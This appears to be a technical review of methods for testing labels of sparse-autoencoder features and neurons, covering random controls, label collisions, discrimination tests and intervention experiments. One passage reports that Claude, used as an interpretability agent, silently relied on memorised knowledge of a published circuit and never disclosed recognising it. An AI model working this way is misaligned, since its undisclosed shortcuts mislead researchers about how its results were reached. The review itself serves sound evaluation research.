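*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained model and makes parts of the SAE random instead. An SAE has an encoder, which computes the activations, and a decoder, which holds the directions it adds up to rebuild the model's internal state. One control fixes the decoder at its random starting values, and another does the same with the encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" control, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

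GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 features from each SAE on Gemma-2-2B, writing each label from up to 15 excerpts that strongly activated the feature. A second copy then used the label to classify 50 texts where the feature fired and 50 where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the best control averaged 0.87, so the control achieved 93 percent of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

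This control is only partly random. Its encoder, which determines when a feature fires, could learn freely, and its decoder directions could also move. A random direction in a 2,304-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any particular target, but it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with the target while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value. The control with a fixed random encoder is more relevant to labels, because it fixes what each feature responds to, apart from its threshold. In that control, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7, so random response patterns produced some labels that scored well, but far fewer.

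On two other measures, the best controls also came close to the trained SAE. In identifying a topic from a single feature, the best control scored 0.69 and the trained SAE scored 0.72. In changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others, a different control scored 0.73 and the trained SAE scored 0.72. Over all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the first measure and 20 of 30 on the second. Korznikov and colleagues say their work is a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

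People find patterns in random directions too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators looked at sets of sentences that most strongly activated various directions in a model. They found patterns in 80 percent of the sets for individual neurons and 82 percent for random directions, but in only 14 percent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. That low rate shows that the annotators weren't just imagining patterns. The sentences that most strongly activate almost any direction tend to resemble each other, so finding a pattern in them is weak evidence that the direction is special.

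### Agreement with published explanations

Some researchers test an automated explainer by checking whether it reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent that uses Claude Opus 4.1 to run experiments on attention heads and other components and describe what each one does. They gave it six circuits that earlier papers had explained. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's descriptions to a published one. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, and so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once.

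Claude and the judge, GPT-5, could both have already known the answer for one circuit, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about it without giving any experimental results, Claude listed the individual heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing them. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that it already knew the circuit.

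Even if Claude didn't remember the published algorithm for a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, it could guess a similar one from the task alone. The matching step also makes some scores easy to reach by chance. One circuit has only two published descriptions to choose from, so a judge who picked at random would be right half the time. The published descriptions can also be wrong. One paper describes a head as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that this token received the most attention in only 42 percent of 150 examples.

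To find out whether Claude used the evidence, they mixed each experimental result with a randomly rearranged copy of itself:

(1 − α) × original result + α × rearranged result

Accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude relied on memory or because it could still make out the original pattern. Claude may still have used its memory when the evidence was clean, since the fall at high α could mean that it trusted misleading results over what it remembered.

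The same concern applies when checking new feature labels against well-known ones. The simplest control is to give the explainer the model's name, the feature's location, and everything else except the excerpts, then see how often its label still matches the published one.

Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't need published answers. They swapped the weights of pairs of heads and measured how much the model's output changed, assuming that heads with the same function are interchangeable. They then scored groups of heads from −1 to 1 according to how much more similar the heads were within groups than between them. On the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2, random groups of the same sizes as the agent's scored −0.28, the agent's groups 0.03, and the experts' groups 0.21. The agent's score was therefore more than halfway from the random score to the experts', although 0.03 would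 look like a failure without those comparisons.

### Reporting the gain

A score is easier to interpret when we report it with its gain over a control:

gain = score with the feature's own label − control's score on the same excerpts

Chen proposes that a score counts as evidence about the label only if it beats the best rule that ignores the label and drops to that rule's level or below when the labels are shuffled. The Neuronpedia judges fail the first condition because their gain over the middle-token rule is −0.14. Jev meets both conditions on ordinary text, where its gain over shuffled labels is 0.32 and the best rule that predicts a firing at one fixed position scores 0.015.

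The control should differ from the real label only in the respect we want to test. For example, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each labeled group of features with a random group that has the same number of features in the same layers. If the control is a random network, its features don't match those of the real network one to one, so we can't subtract a control score from each feature's score and can only compare averages or whole distributions.

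A feature's gain can be misleading when measured on a single draw of excerpts. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a feature in Pythia-160m for which the explainer wrote almost the same label five times, always about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. If a shuffled label scored zero, the simulation gain would be large on one draw and negative on another. The tester should therefore calculate the gain separately for several draws and report the average and the range.

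Suppose "plural nouns" has an average balanced accuracy of 0.80 over five draws, and the controls give these results:

| Control | Control's score | Average gain | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.28 |
| Best rule that ignores the label | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| List of trigger tokens | 0.78 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.07 |

The first two rows show that the judge needed a relevant label to do this well. The last row shows that a list of words from the source excerpts would have been about as useful. A feature that fires on plural nouns in general should often fire on plural nouns that aren't on the list, so the tester should next check whether this feature fires on any of them.

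## Check whether the label separates the feature from its neighbours

Even if the feature fires on plural nouns outside the list, and "plural nouns" outperforms every control, the label may be just as true of a hundred other features. A reader then learns what those features have in common, but not what distinguishes this one. McCann (2026) calls this problem descriptive collision in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* and finds that it is common even in expert-written labels.

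Marks and colleagues published short descriptive labels for features in Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2B. McCann analysed 722 of these features and found only 235 distinct labels; 82.1 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features in 18 places in the two models. Another 36 features had the label "plural animate nouns", and 18 had "plural subjects".

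### How far a label narrows the choice

McCann measures how much a label reveals about a feature's identity. Imagine that someone picks a feature at random and tells us only its label. The information in the labels, in bits, is

information = log₂N − Σ (n/N) log₂n

Here N is the number of features, n is the number that share a particular label, and the sum runs over the distinct labels. The first term is the number of bits needed to identify one feature, where each bit halves the number of candidates. The sum is the average number of bits still needed after we read the label.

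Suppose four of eight features share the label "plural nouns" and the other four each have a unique label. Identifying one of the eight takes log₂8 = 3 bits. If we pick a feature at random and read only its label, half the time the label is "plural nouns". That leaves four candidates, so we still need 2 bits. The other half of the time, the label identifies the feature. On average we still need 1 bit, so the labels carry 2 of the 3 bits.

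For the 722 real features, the labels provide 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a feature. The missing 2.85 bits leave, on average, the equivalent of a choice among about seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns", which 101 features share, accounts for about a third of the shortfall, since (101/722) × log₂101 = 0.93 bits.

Marks and colleagues labeled many features that deal with the same few grammatical distinctions, so a random sample of features from a large dictionary would probably contain fewer identical labels. Readers also usually know which layer and component a feature comes from. This narrows "plural nouns" to an average of between five and six features per location, but it doesn't help with the ten features labeled "she", which all come from the same layer and component.

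The measure also compares only the wording of labels, so it counts "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels, although a judge would make much the same predictions from both. Adding a serial number to every label would raise the information to the full 9.50 bits, but nobody would learn more about where the features fire. We therefore need a test that uses text.

### The discrimination test

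McCann proposes the following procedure, which has not yet been run on real labels:

1. Record which texts in a large collection make each feature fire.
2. Find the features that fire on the most similar texts. McCann uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of texts on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does.
3. For each of these neighbours, collect pairs of texts. In each pair, one text makes only the labeled feature fire, and the other makes only the neighbour fire.
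4. Show the judge the label and both texts, and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each.
5. Calculate the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the text on which the labeled feature fires.

The Pythia-70m feature that responds most to plural nouns for people has a neighbour that responds mostly to concrete objects. "The women left" might activate only the first feature, and "The trucks left" only the second. A judge given the label "plural nouns" has no reason to prefer either sentence, so the label should score about 0.5. A judge given "plural nouns for people" will choose "The women left". But that label may not distinguish it from the feature that fires on "poems", "monks" and "songs", because "monks" also fits the label. The test therefore shows which neighbours a label fails to exclude, and the neighbours' texts supply near misses, so the tester doesn't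 have to invent them.

McCann's formula counts a pair as correct only if the probabilities differ in the right direction. A judge who gave both sentences 0.9 every time would score 0 rather than 0.5, so a tester should count a tie as half a success. McCann suggests eight neighbours with four pairs each. This requires rating only 64 texts, but it makes the score rather noisy. A judge who guesses would get at least 21 of 32 independent pairs right about 5.5 percent of the time.

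A high score doesn't show that the label has the right scope. "Nouns for people" would distinguish the feature from the neighbour that responds to trucks as easily as "plural nouns for people" does, even though it wrongly predicts that the feature fires on "woman". McCann intends discrimination to supplement the other scores.

EleutherAI had tried a simpler version in 2024. For each feature, its researchers found the ten others with the most similar decoder directions, and used the texts that most strongly activated those neighbours as the silent examples in a detection test. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80 percent to about chance, and rose again when they used more distant neighbours. But similar features often fire on the same text, and the researchers didn't remove texts that activated both. Some of the supposedly silent examples must therefore have made the labelled feature fire,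 a problem that McCann's third step corrects.

The result also depends on which neighbours the tester chooses. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that similar decoder directions show only that two features add similar things to the model's internal state, not that they are active on the same tokens. For an input claim, it is therefore better to choose neighbours that fire similarly. However, a token-by-token comparison finds no overlap between a feature for "men" and a feature for "lamps", so it misses a pair that a vague label can easily confuse. A tester can avoid this by comparing firings over whole passages and by adding any features that already have the same or nearly the same label.

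### Can detection scores see the problem?

McCann proves that if two features share a label and fire on exactly the same test texts, any score that depends only on the label and the firings must be the same for both. The proof is correct, but it leaves out the interesting case, where features share a label but fire on different texts. In the case it does cover, the discrimination test can't be run either, because no text separates the two features, and their input claims ought to be identical.

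McCann acknowledges that the assumption is strong and argues that features with the same label will usually fire on similar texts and so get similar scores. How similar the firings have to be depends on how accurate the label is. Suppose 100 texts fit "plural nouns", and the label has a precision and recall of 0.9 for each of two features. Each feature then fires on 90 of the matching texts and 10 others. They must both fire on at least 80 of the matches, so their Jaccard similarity is at least

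80 / (100 + 20) = 0.67

Now suppose the label has a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, the averages that Huang and colleagues found for OpenAI's labels. Each feature fires on 64 matching texts and 64 others, and the two could have as little in common as

28 / (100 + 128) = 0.12

A label with very high precision and recall is therefore unlikely to fit features with different firing patterns. Detection scores fail to reveal the problem, mostly because the silent texts are chosen at random and broad labels can still score well. Paulo and colleagues wrote that the selection of silent examples needed refinement. For a moderately accurate label, the discrimination test shows which other features the label fits, which precision and recall don't show.

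McCann also proposes a correction that takes less compute, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01. The correction penalises a label for being true of several features, even if they are duplicates that deserve the same label. If only two features shared "plural nouns", its adjusted score would be 0.475, lower than the 0.5 that a useless label would get if only one feature had it. An author could also avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural". The number of features sharing a label is worth reporting separately.

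### Automatic labels

McCann expects automatic labels to collide at least as often as human ones, because explainers see fewer activations and write in a narrower style. The study includes no automatic labels, so this is untested. Identical wording may well be rarer among automatic labels, since many are longer than the human labels, which average three words. McCann's count also leaves out the notes that came with several human labels, such as one restricting a plural-noun feature to algebra.

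*SAEExplainer* provides some evidence on how often features with dissimilar decoder directions get similar labels. It compares labels for 2,000 features in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, focusing on the tenth of all pairs whose decoder directions are least alike. With Neuronpedia's default labels, 15.9 percent of these pairs were also among the tenth of all pairs with the most similar labels. If the labels were unrelated to the directions, the figure would be about 10 percent. It was 6.7 percent for labels written by Claude and 3.7 percent for the paper's own method. In one example, Neuronpedia describes two features as technical terms, one related to web development and design, the other to databases and software development. However, the study ranked label similarity only within each method, and it didn't check whether the features fire on different texts.

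Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, did look at what features fire on. They found more than 150 features in Llama 3.1 whose automatic labels mention coffee. Three of these, each in a different layer, share the label "references to coffee", but one of them responds to the token "coff" and not to coffee. Five others, all in one layer, have different labels, so McCann's measure would count no collision among them.

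For each of these five, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that fit its label better than the other labels, such as "WiFi" for cafés and coffee culture, or "Pinot Noir" for drinks. They then measured all five features on all five lists, scaling each feature by its highest activation. Only two of the lists activated the intended feature most strongly.

One feature is labeled as referring to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", but it fires mainly on words that follow "cup of" or "drank". It fires on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone, so a judge using the label to choose between those two texts would pick the wrong one. A label about words that follow "cup of" and "drank" would easily separate this feature from its neighbours, so the problem here is the label. The feature was also at a disadvantage because many of the test phrases had no surrounding sentence.

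### When the features are duplicates

In other cases, no better label exists because two features do nearly the same thing. McCann lists this as a limitation and gives the example of a model that represents one concept in several layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a direction that controls refusal may be only one of several places where a model represents refusal.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined how often this happens within a single SAE. They took pairs of features whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction, and checked where each feature fired. For comparison, they matched some of these pairs with pairs from the same SAE whose features fired about as often but had a similarity below 0.3.

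| How the two features fire | Similar directions | Dissimilar directions |
|---|---|---|
| In almost the same places | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| One mostly where the other does | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| In largely separate places | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| With partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |

"Almost the same places" means at least 80 percent of each feature's firings coincide with the other's. A shared label is therefore reasonable for roughly three in ten of the pairs with similar directions. For the rest, the tester can find plenty of text on which only one feature fires. We can't tell from these percentages how many of McCann's shared labels are harmless, because Zhang and Wang selected pairs by direction, not by label, and never compared features from different layers.

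Duplicates are more common among the features that researchers are especially likely to come across. In the median SAE, the quarter of features that contribute most to total activation had 1.64 times as many near-parallel partners as the average active feature. Some duplication may be a by-product of training. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests a related method of learning a dictionary and reports that 29 percent of the entries for Pythia-160M were near-duplicates. It reports none when a penalty on similar directions was added during training.

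A low discrimination score can mean that the label is vague or that the neighbour is a duplicate. The tester should check how much the two features overlap before concluding that the label is vague. If they agree on nearly all their firings, the few texts where they differ may reflect only small differences in activation strength near the firing threshold, and even the best label would score little better than chance.

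Even when features fire in separate places, the difference can be hard to put into words. Zhang and Wang had GPT-5.6 Sol read excerpts for the pairs of features that have similar directions but mostly fire in separate places. The model read each pair twice, and in 15.8 percent of pairs it judged both times that the features covered different subclasses of one category. For example, one feature fires on "they" and its partner on "he" and "she". The label "third-person pronouns" would fit both, and adding "plural" or "singular" would separate them. For about half the pairs, the model had too little evidence to decide in at least one reading.

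In another pair, one feature fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", and they fired together at only 7 of 366 firing positions. But Zhang and Wang found that adding either feature's direction to the model's internal state raised the score of the same next word, "aim", by similar amounts across 18 prompts. They call such a pair shards of one direction. The two features' input claims should differ, but a role claim about promoting "aim" could be true of both.

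## Predict what happens when the feature is changed

Features that fire on the same text can also have different functions. For example, OpenAI's neuron that fires on periods might signal that a capital letter is coming, or it might count sentences.

We can distinguish the two roles only by changing the activation. Suppose we set the neuron to zero at the second period of a five-sentence passage, then ask the model how many sentences the passage contains.

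| Role claim | Word after the changed period | Answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Signals a capital letter | More likely to be in lower case | Five |
| Counts sentences | Still capitalised | Four |

The label "periods" doesn't predict either result.

### Setting up the test

Before changing the feature, the tester should write down a prediction that specifies the text, the position, the new activation, and how the output will change. A large enough change to the internal state nearly always affects the output, and someone who knows the label can often find a way to connect the effect to it afterwards.

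The task must be one the model already performs well. If a model can't count sentences, switching off a neuron can't impair its counting, so we would learn nothing about the neuron from the test.

With an SAE feature, the tester also has to avoid changing anything else. Replacing the internal state x with the SAE's approximation of it can alter the output even if every activation stays the same. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends an edit that keeps the part the SAE misses:

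x′ = x + (new activation − old activation) × v

Lowering a plural-noun feature from 8 to 0 subtracts 8v from x, where v is the feature's direction, and leaves the rest of x unchanged. The model may still never reach the edited state on its own, so it is usually safer to set the feature to a value it takes on a similar real text than to an extreme value.

Two comparisons help in judging the result. The first is with the effect of making the same change to random features that are active on the same text. If their effects are just as large, choosing features by label worked no better than choosing at random. The second is with the effect of changing the features whose activations correlate best with the concept, whatever their labels say. If these do as well as the features chosen by label, the labels added no information beyond the recorded activations.

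### "The year after 2023 is"

In the same audit that measured precision and recall, Huang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's labels identify neurons that the model uses. Their method, the interchange intervention, needs two texts that differ in one place. The model continues "The year after 2023 is" with "2024", and "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". We record a neuron's activation on the second text and insert it while the model processes the first. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses for this task, the output should change to "2001". If the output is still "2024", it doesn't. The role claim predicts that, for every such pair,

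output(first text with the second text's activation) = output(second text)

The years are only an illustration. For the experiment, Huang and colleagues chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and plural forms, and wrote two tasks for each. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. They checked that GPT-2 XL solved each task on at least 30 different words, then made 256 pairs of texts and counted how often the output changed as predicted.

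Huang and colleagues changed groups of neurons, from the top 1 percent up to all of them, chosen at random, by OpenAI's labels and their scores, or by raw correlation. On most tasks, groups chosen by label did about as well as random groups, and numbers were the only exception. Groups chosen by raw correlation did much better than both on every task, including numbers. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80 percent of the whole layer's effect. They found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

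The comparison is somewhat unfair to the labels. The correlation method picked neurons by their activations on the test texts, whereas OpenAI's labels came from other text. Some concepts also have very few labels. Only 0.1 percent of the labels concern plural forms, which is about 300 neurons, or six per layer if spread evenly. The smallest group tested, 1 percent of a layer, has 64 neurons, so most of a group chosen for plural forms would have labels about something else. This shortage can't be the whole explanation, because 9 percent of the labels concern verbs and those did no better.

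The test is also stricter than many labels require. A neuron that responds equally to every year would have the same activation on "2000" and "2023", so swapping those activations would change nothing, even if the model relied on the neuron to recognise years. If the label "years" is taken to mean that the neuron detects years, the tester should take the second activation from a text with a word such as "college" in the same position. However, raw correlation also selects neurons for detecting a concept, and it did well on the same tasks, so the labels did lose useful information.

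### Later results for SAE features

These results concern neurons in a 2019 model. Solinsky and Pakhomov's experiments on plural nouns show that SAE features can have more predictable effects. However, what activates an SAE feature often predicts its effect poorly.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each of 6,800 features from two Gemma-2 models an input score and an output score. They first used the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final internal state into scores for the next token. This gave them a list of tokens that the feature should promote, and they kept the top 20. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on these tokens. The output score measures how much more probable the top token becomes when they amplify the feature after the words "In my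 experience,".

High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones, and few features had both. One feature in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. When set to a high value, it made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the preceding word had been "primary". So the feature does not make the model write "primary", but the result is what we would expect if it marks the current word as "primary".

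Better label scores are also only weakly associated with better control over the output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models. They gave each SAE an interpretability score, based on how well a judge could use its labels to predict firings, and a steering score, based on how well amplifying its features put the intended concept into fluent, relevant text. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient:

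τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The result was 0.30, so if we ignore ties, the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. When Wang and colleagues used only the features that changed the next-token probabilities most, the association disappeared.

A comparison can also favor random features over the selected ones. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features whose activations predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They removed those that mainly tracked the format of the question and changed the rest one at a time in two Gemma 3 models. They measured how far each change moved the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer.

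| Where they changed the feature | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| In the question or the answer options | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| At the last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 |

The selected features had somewhat more influence than random ones in the question and options, but less at the last token. Changing them corrected only 0.19 percent of wrong answers, against 0.06 percent for random features. The direction of the effect also wasn't stable when Nourbakhsh and colleagues reordered the options or changed the prompt's format. If one of these features caused errors, the direction of its effect should be stable, so these results count against a causal claim, even though the activations do predict errors.

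Features picked by another method moved the margin at the last token by 1.76, but they were active on 58 percent of prompts, compared with about 0.1 percent for the selected and random features. They didn't correct detectably more answers, so a large effect on the margin isn't enough to show that a feature has the claimed role.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing SAE features only by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour is a suboptimal way to steer it. A claim about a feature's role should predict the effect of changing the feature better than this correlation does.

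### Labels written from a feature's effects

Researchers can also base the label on the outputs from the start. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. VocabProj gives the explainer the tokens that the logit lens ranks highest and lowest for a feature. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

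One way to test a label is to amplify the feature to four strengths while the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and then do the same with two random features. A judge reads the label and the three sets of texts, and picks the set that fits the label. A judge who guessed would be right a third of the time.

Labels written from activating text were generally better at predicting what makes a feature fire, and labels written from outputs were better at predicting what happens when the feature is changed. The differences sometimes reached 15 to 30 percent. Labels that combined both types of evidence usually did best on both tests. In a sample of 100 features whose labels had passed both tests, the input and output labels were similar for only 41. For another 23, they described different aspects of the feature that made sense together.

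One feature fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and amplifying it promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". If so, removing its activation from "The two airlines started a bidding" should lower the probability of "war", which neither fact alone would lead us to expect. Removing the feature is a more relevant test than amplifying it on the prompt "I think", because the claim is about what the feature does in ordinary text, and amplifying it only shows what it can do at an unusual strength.

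Paulo and colleagues also write labels from outputs. Their explainer sees ten prompts and the tokens whose probabilities rose most when they increased the feature's activation. They then calculate an intervention score on 30 other prompts:

score = average of [log P(label | text written with the change) − log P(label | text written without it)]

P is the probability that another language model gives to the label after reading the text. If the label is ten times as likely after the changed text as after the original, that pair contributes log 10, or about 2.3. A strong enough intervention can make almost any feature look interpretable by forcing the model to repeat a few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal strength, measured by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities.

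Labels for a trained SAE's features had higher intervention scores than shuffled labels or labels for an SAE with random weights, especially with stronger interventions. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature in that layer promotes words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Discarding every feature with a poor input label would exclude this one, although its effect is easy to describe.

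### Restating the output

Suppose amplifying a feature makes "reputation", "image" and "prestige" more likely, and the explainer writes the label "promotes 'reputation', 'image' and 'prestige'". If the tester amplifies the feature again and counts those three words, the label will pass, even though it only restates the outputs the explainer saw, just as other labels restate the activation pattern.

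Part of Arad and colleagues' evaluation comes close to this. A feature gets a high output score if amplifying it promotes a token from its logit-lens list on one prompt. They measured steering success by counting tokens from the same list in continuations of 50 other prompts. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average count from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This shows that the effect carries over to new prompts, but not that the features control anything beyond the tokens on their lists.

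Their results on AxBench, a steering benchmark, are more informative. A language model judges whether the generated text expresses a concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. In one layer, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 out of 2 when they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.1. The second average excludes the features that failed this filter, so the increase shows that output scores help find features that steer well. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.08.

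Paulo and colleagues and Gur-Arieh and colleagues both reduce the circularity by using different prompts for writing labels and scoring them. A label that passes describes a regularity in the feature's effects. However, both scores could still favour a label that lists words. Language models tend to give a word a higher probability once it has appeared, so a label that quotes the promoted words can gain from copying under the intervention score. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, a list of promoted words would usually be enough to reject texts from two random features. The test would be harder if those features were replaced with ones that promote related words.

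A tester can check whether a feature promotes a concept or only a list of words by choosing prompts where the concept calls for other words. Amplifying the feature in a French text should make "réputation" or "renommée" more likely if it promotes talk of reputation in general, but not if it promotes only the three English words. A task with its own right answer is an even better test. For example, a claim that a feature represents plural nouns predicts how changing it will affect the model's choice between "is" and "are".

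An output label can also help predict which inputs activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma-2 2B that had never fired on a large collection of text. For each feature, they used the output label and the tokens behind it to make 1,600 prompts that might activate it. At least one prompt worked for 62 percent of the features from SAEs on the model's running internal state, but for only 9 percent of those from SAEs on its feedforward layers. This is evidence beyond the outputs, but the test is easy to pass because a feature has to fire only once in 1,600 attempts. In 73 percent of the successful cases, a prompt with just one token after the start marker was enough. Trying the same number of random tokens would show how much the output labels helped.

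### Labels from weights and circuits

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use a third kind of evidence, the connections inside the network. They work with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate a feedforward layer instead of reproducing the internal state. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is then approximately

earlier feature's activation × (d · e)

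where d is the direction that the earlier feature adds to the internal state and e is the direction that the later feature responds to. The product d · e depends only on the weights, so anyone can calculate it without running the model on any text.

WeightLens looks for unusually large connections to a feature from tokens and earlier features, and uses them to list tokens that might activate that feature. It then runs the model on each token alone and keeps only those that make the feature fire. For one feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the strongest direct connections were from "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. But it also had a very strong connection from a layer-18 feature that fires on "all", and the layer-20 feature fires on forms of "all".

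Calling this an "all" feature would only restate the pattern, whereas describing its connection to layer 18 gives part of the mechanism behind it. We can also predict from this connection that switching off the layer-18 feature would reduce the layer-20 feature's activation on "all".

WeightLens works only for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It found validated descriptions for 59 percent of features in GPT-2, 33 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. Its descriptions can also include tokens that the feature promotes, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat these as optional because the method cannot validate them.

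For features that depend on context, their second method, CircuitLens, traces which earlier words contributed to the feature's activation through the attention heads, and which of the next 15 generated tokens the feature helped produce. One feature in layer 21 fires on "on" and on certain verbs. This pattern suggests little about its main effect, which is to promote phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". The tracing treats attention patterns and other nonlinear steps as fixed, so its result is a hypothesis that still needs to be tested by intervention. For example, removing this feature's activation after "The decision was made on" should make "the basis of" less likely.

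Golimblevskaia and colleagues also changed single features and had a judge check whether the described concept became more or less common in the output. All the labeling methods they compared scored low, including those based only on activations. The researchers suggest that other features may serve the same function, and that changing groups of features or whole circuits would give more reliable results.

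### When the output doesn't change

A failed intervention can mean that the role claim is false, but a feature that the model really uses can also fail the test. Suppose two features both signal a plural subject. What happens when we change one depends on how the model combines them:

| Change | Either feature is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one from a plural sentence | Still "are" | Changes to "is" |
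| Remove both | Changes to "is" | Changes to "is" |
| Add one to a singular sentence | Changes to "are" | Still "is" |
| Add both | Changes to "are" | Changes to "are" |

In the first column, removing either feature alone has no effect, although each is enough to produce the plural verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov's feature was closer to the case in the second column, because removing it had a much larger effect than adding it. A tester who tries both removing and adding a feature is less likely to miss its role.

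Networks can also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, another layer increases its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same after researchers remove single attention heads, across all kinds of training text, though the repair is noisy and incomplete. Partial compensation may leave the same word as the most likely answer, so the tester should measure changes in probability as well as changes in the answer.

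*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent repair is often an opposing effect that was already present in the intact model. Suppose a component adds 4 to the model's preference for the right word, and a second component responds to it by subtracting 3. Removing the first also removes the opposition, so the preference falls by only 1. If this is right, researchers can look for the opposition before removing anything. Most of this evidence concerns attention heads and layers, and *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether features behave the same way.

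Changing a group of features can avoid these problems, but a large enough group will affect almost any task. When Huang and colleagues changed all the neurons in GPT-2 XL's feedforward layers, they found effects on every task. The right comparison is therefore a random group of the same size, changed with the same strength.

A successful intervention can also be misleading, because the edit may work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. The survey describes a counterexample of this kind by Makelov and colleagues. For example, an internal state might have two numbers. The first is 2 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, but no later part of the model uses it. The second affects the verb, but is always 0 in ordinary text. A feature whose direction combines the two equally will track plurals perfectly. Setting this feature to its singular value in a plural sentence changes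 the state from (2, 0) to (1, −1). The second number is no longer zero, so the verb changes, even though the feature played no part in choosing the original verb. One way to detect the problem is to replace each number separately with its value from a singular sentence, which would leave the verb unchanged.

If setting the period neuron to zero changes neither the capital letter nor the sentence count, we should reject the claim that the model needs this neuron for either task on the texts we tried. Huang and colleagues count each further task where the predicted effect doesn't appear as some evidence against a role claim, which is reasonable if the tasks are varied and the model can solve them. Before we reject the weaker claim that the neuron contributes to one of the tasks, we should also set it to zero together with the other neurons that fire on periods, and compare the result with zeroing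 equally large random groups of neurons.

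## Test longer explanations generated from activations

So far we have tested short labels for single features. Some newer methods describe a model's whole internal state at one token in several short passages of ordinary English. These texts make many claims at once, including ambitious role claims, such as that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects that someone is testing it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the best-known method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic. It needs no human labels and has a built-in score. But the score measures whether a text contains enough information to rebuild the internal state, so a text can score well while making false claims about that state.

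### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt in which the internal state, h, replaces one token's usual vector, and it writes four or five passages describing that state. The second, the reconstructor, reads only these passages and produces a vector, ĥ, as an estimate of h. Both models are trained to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

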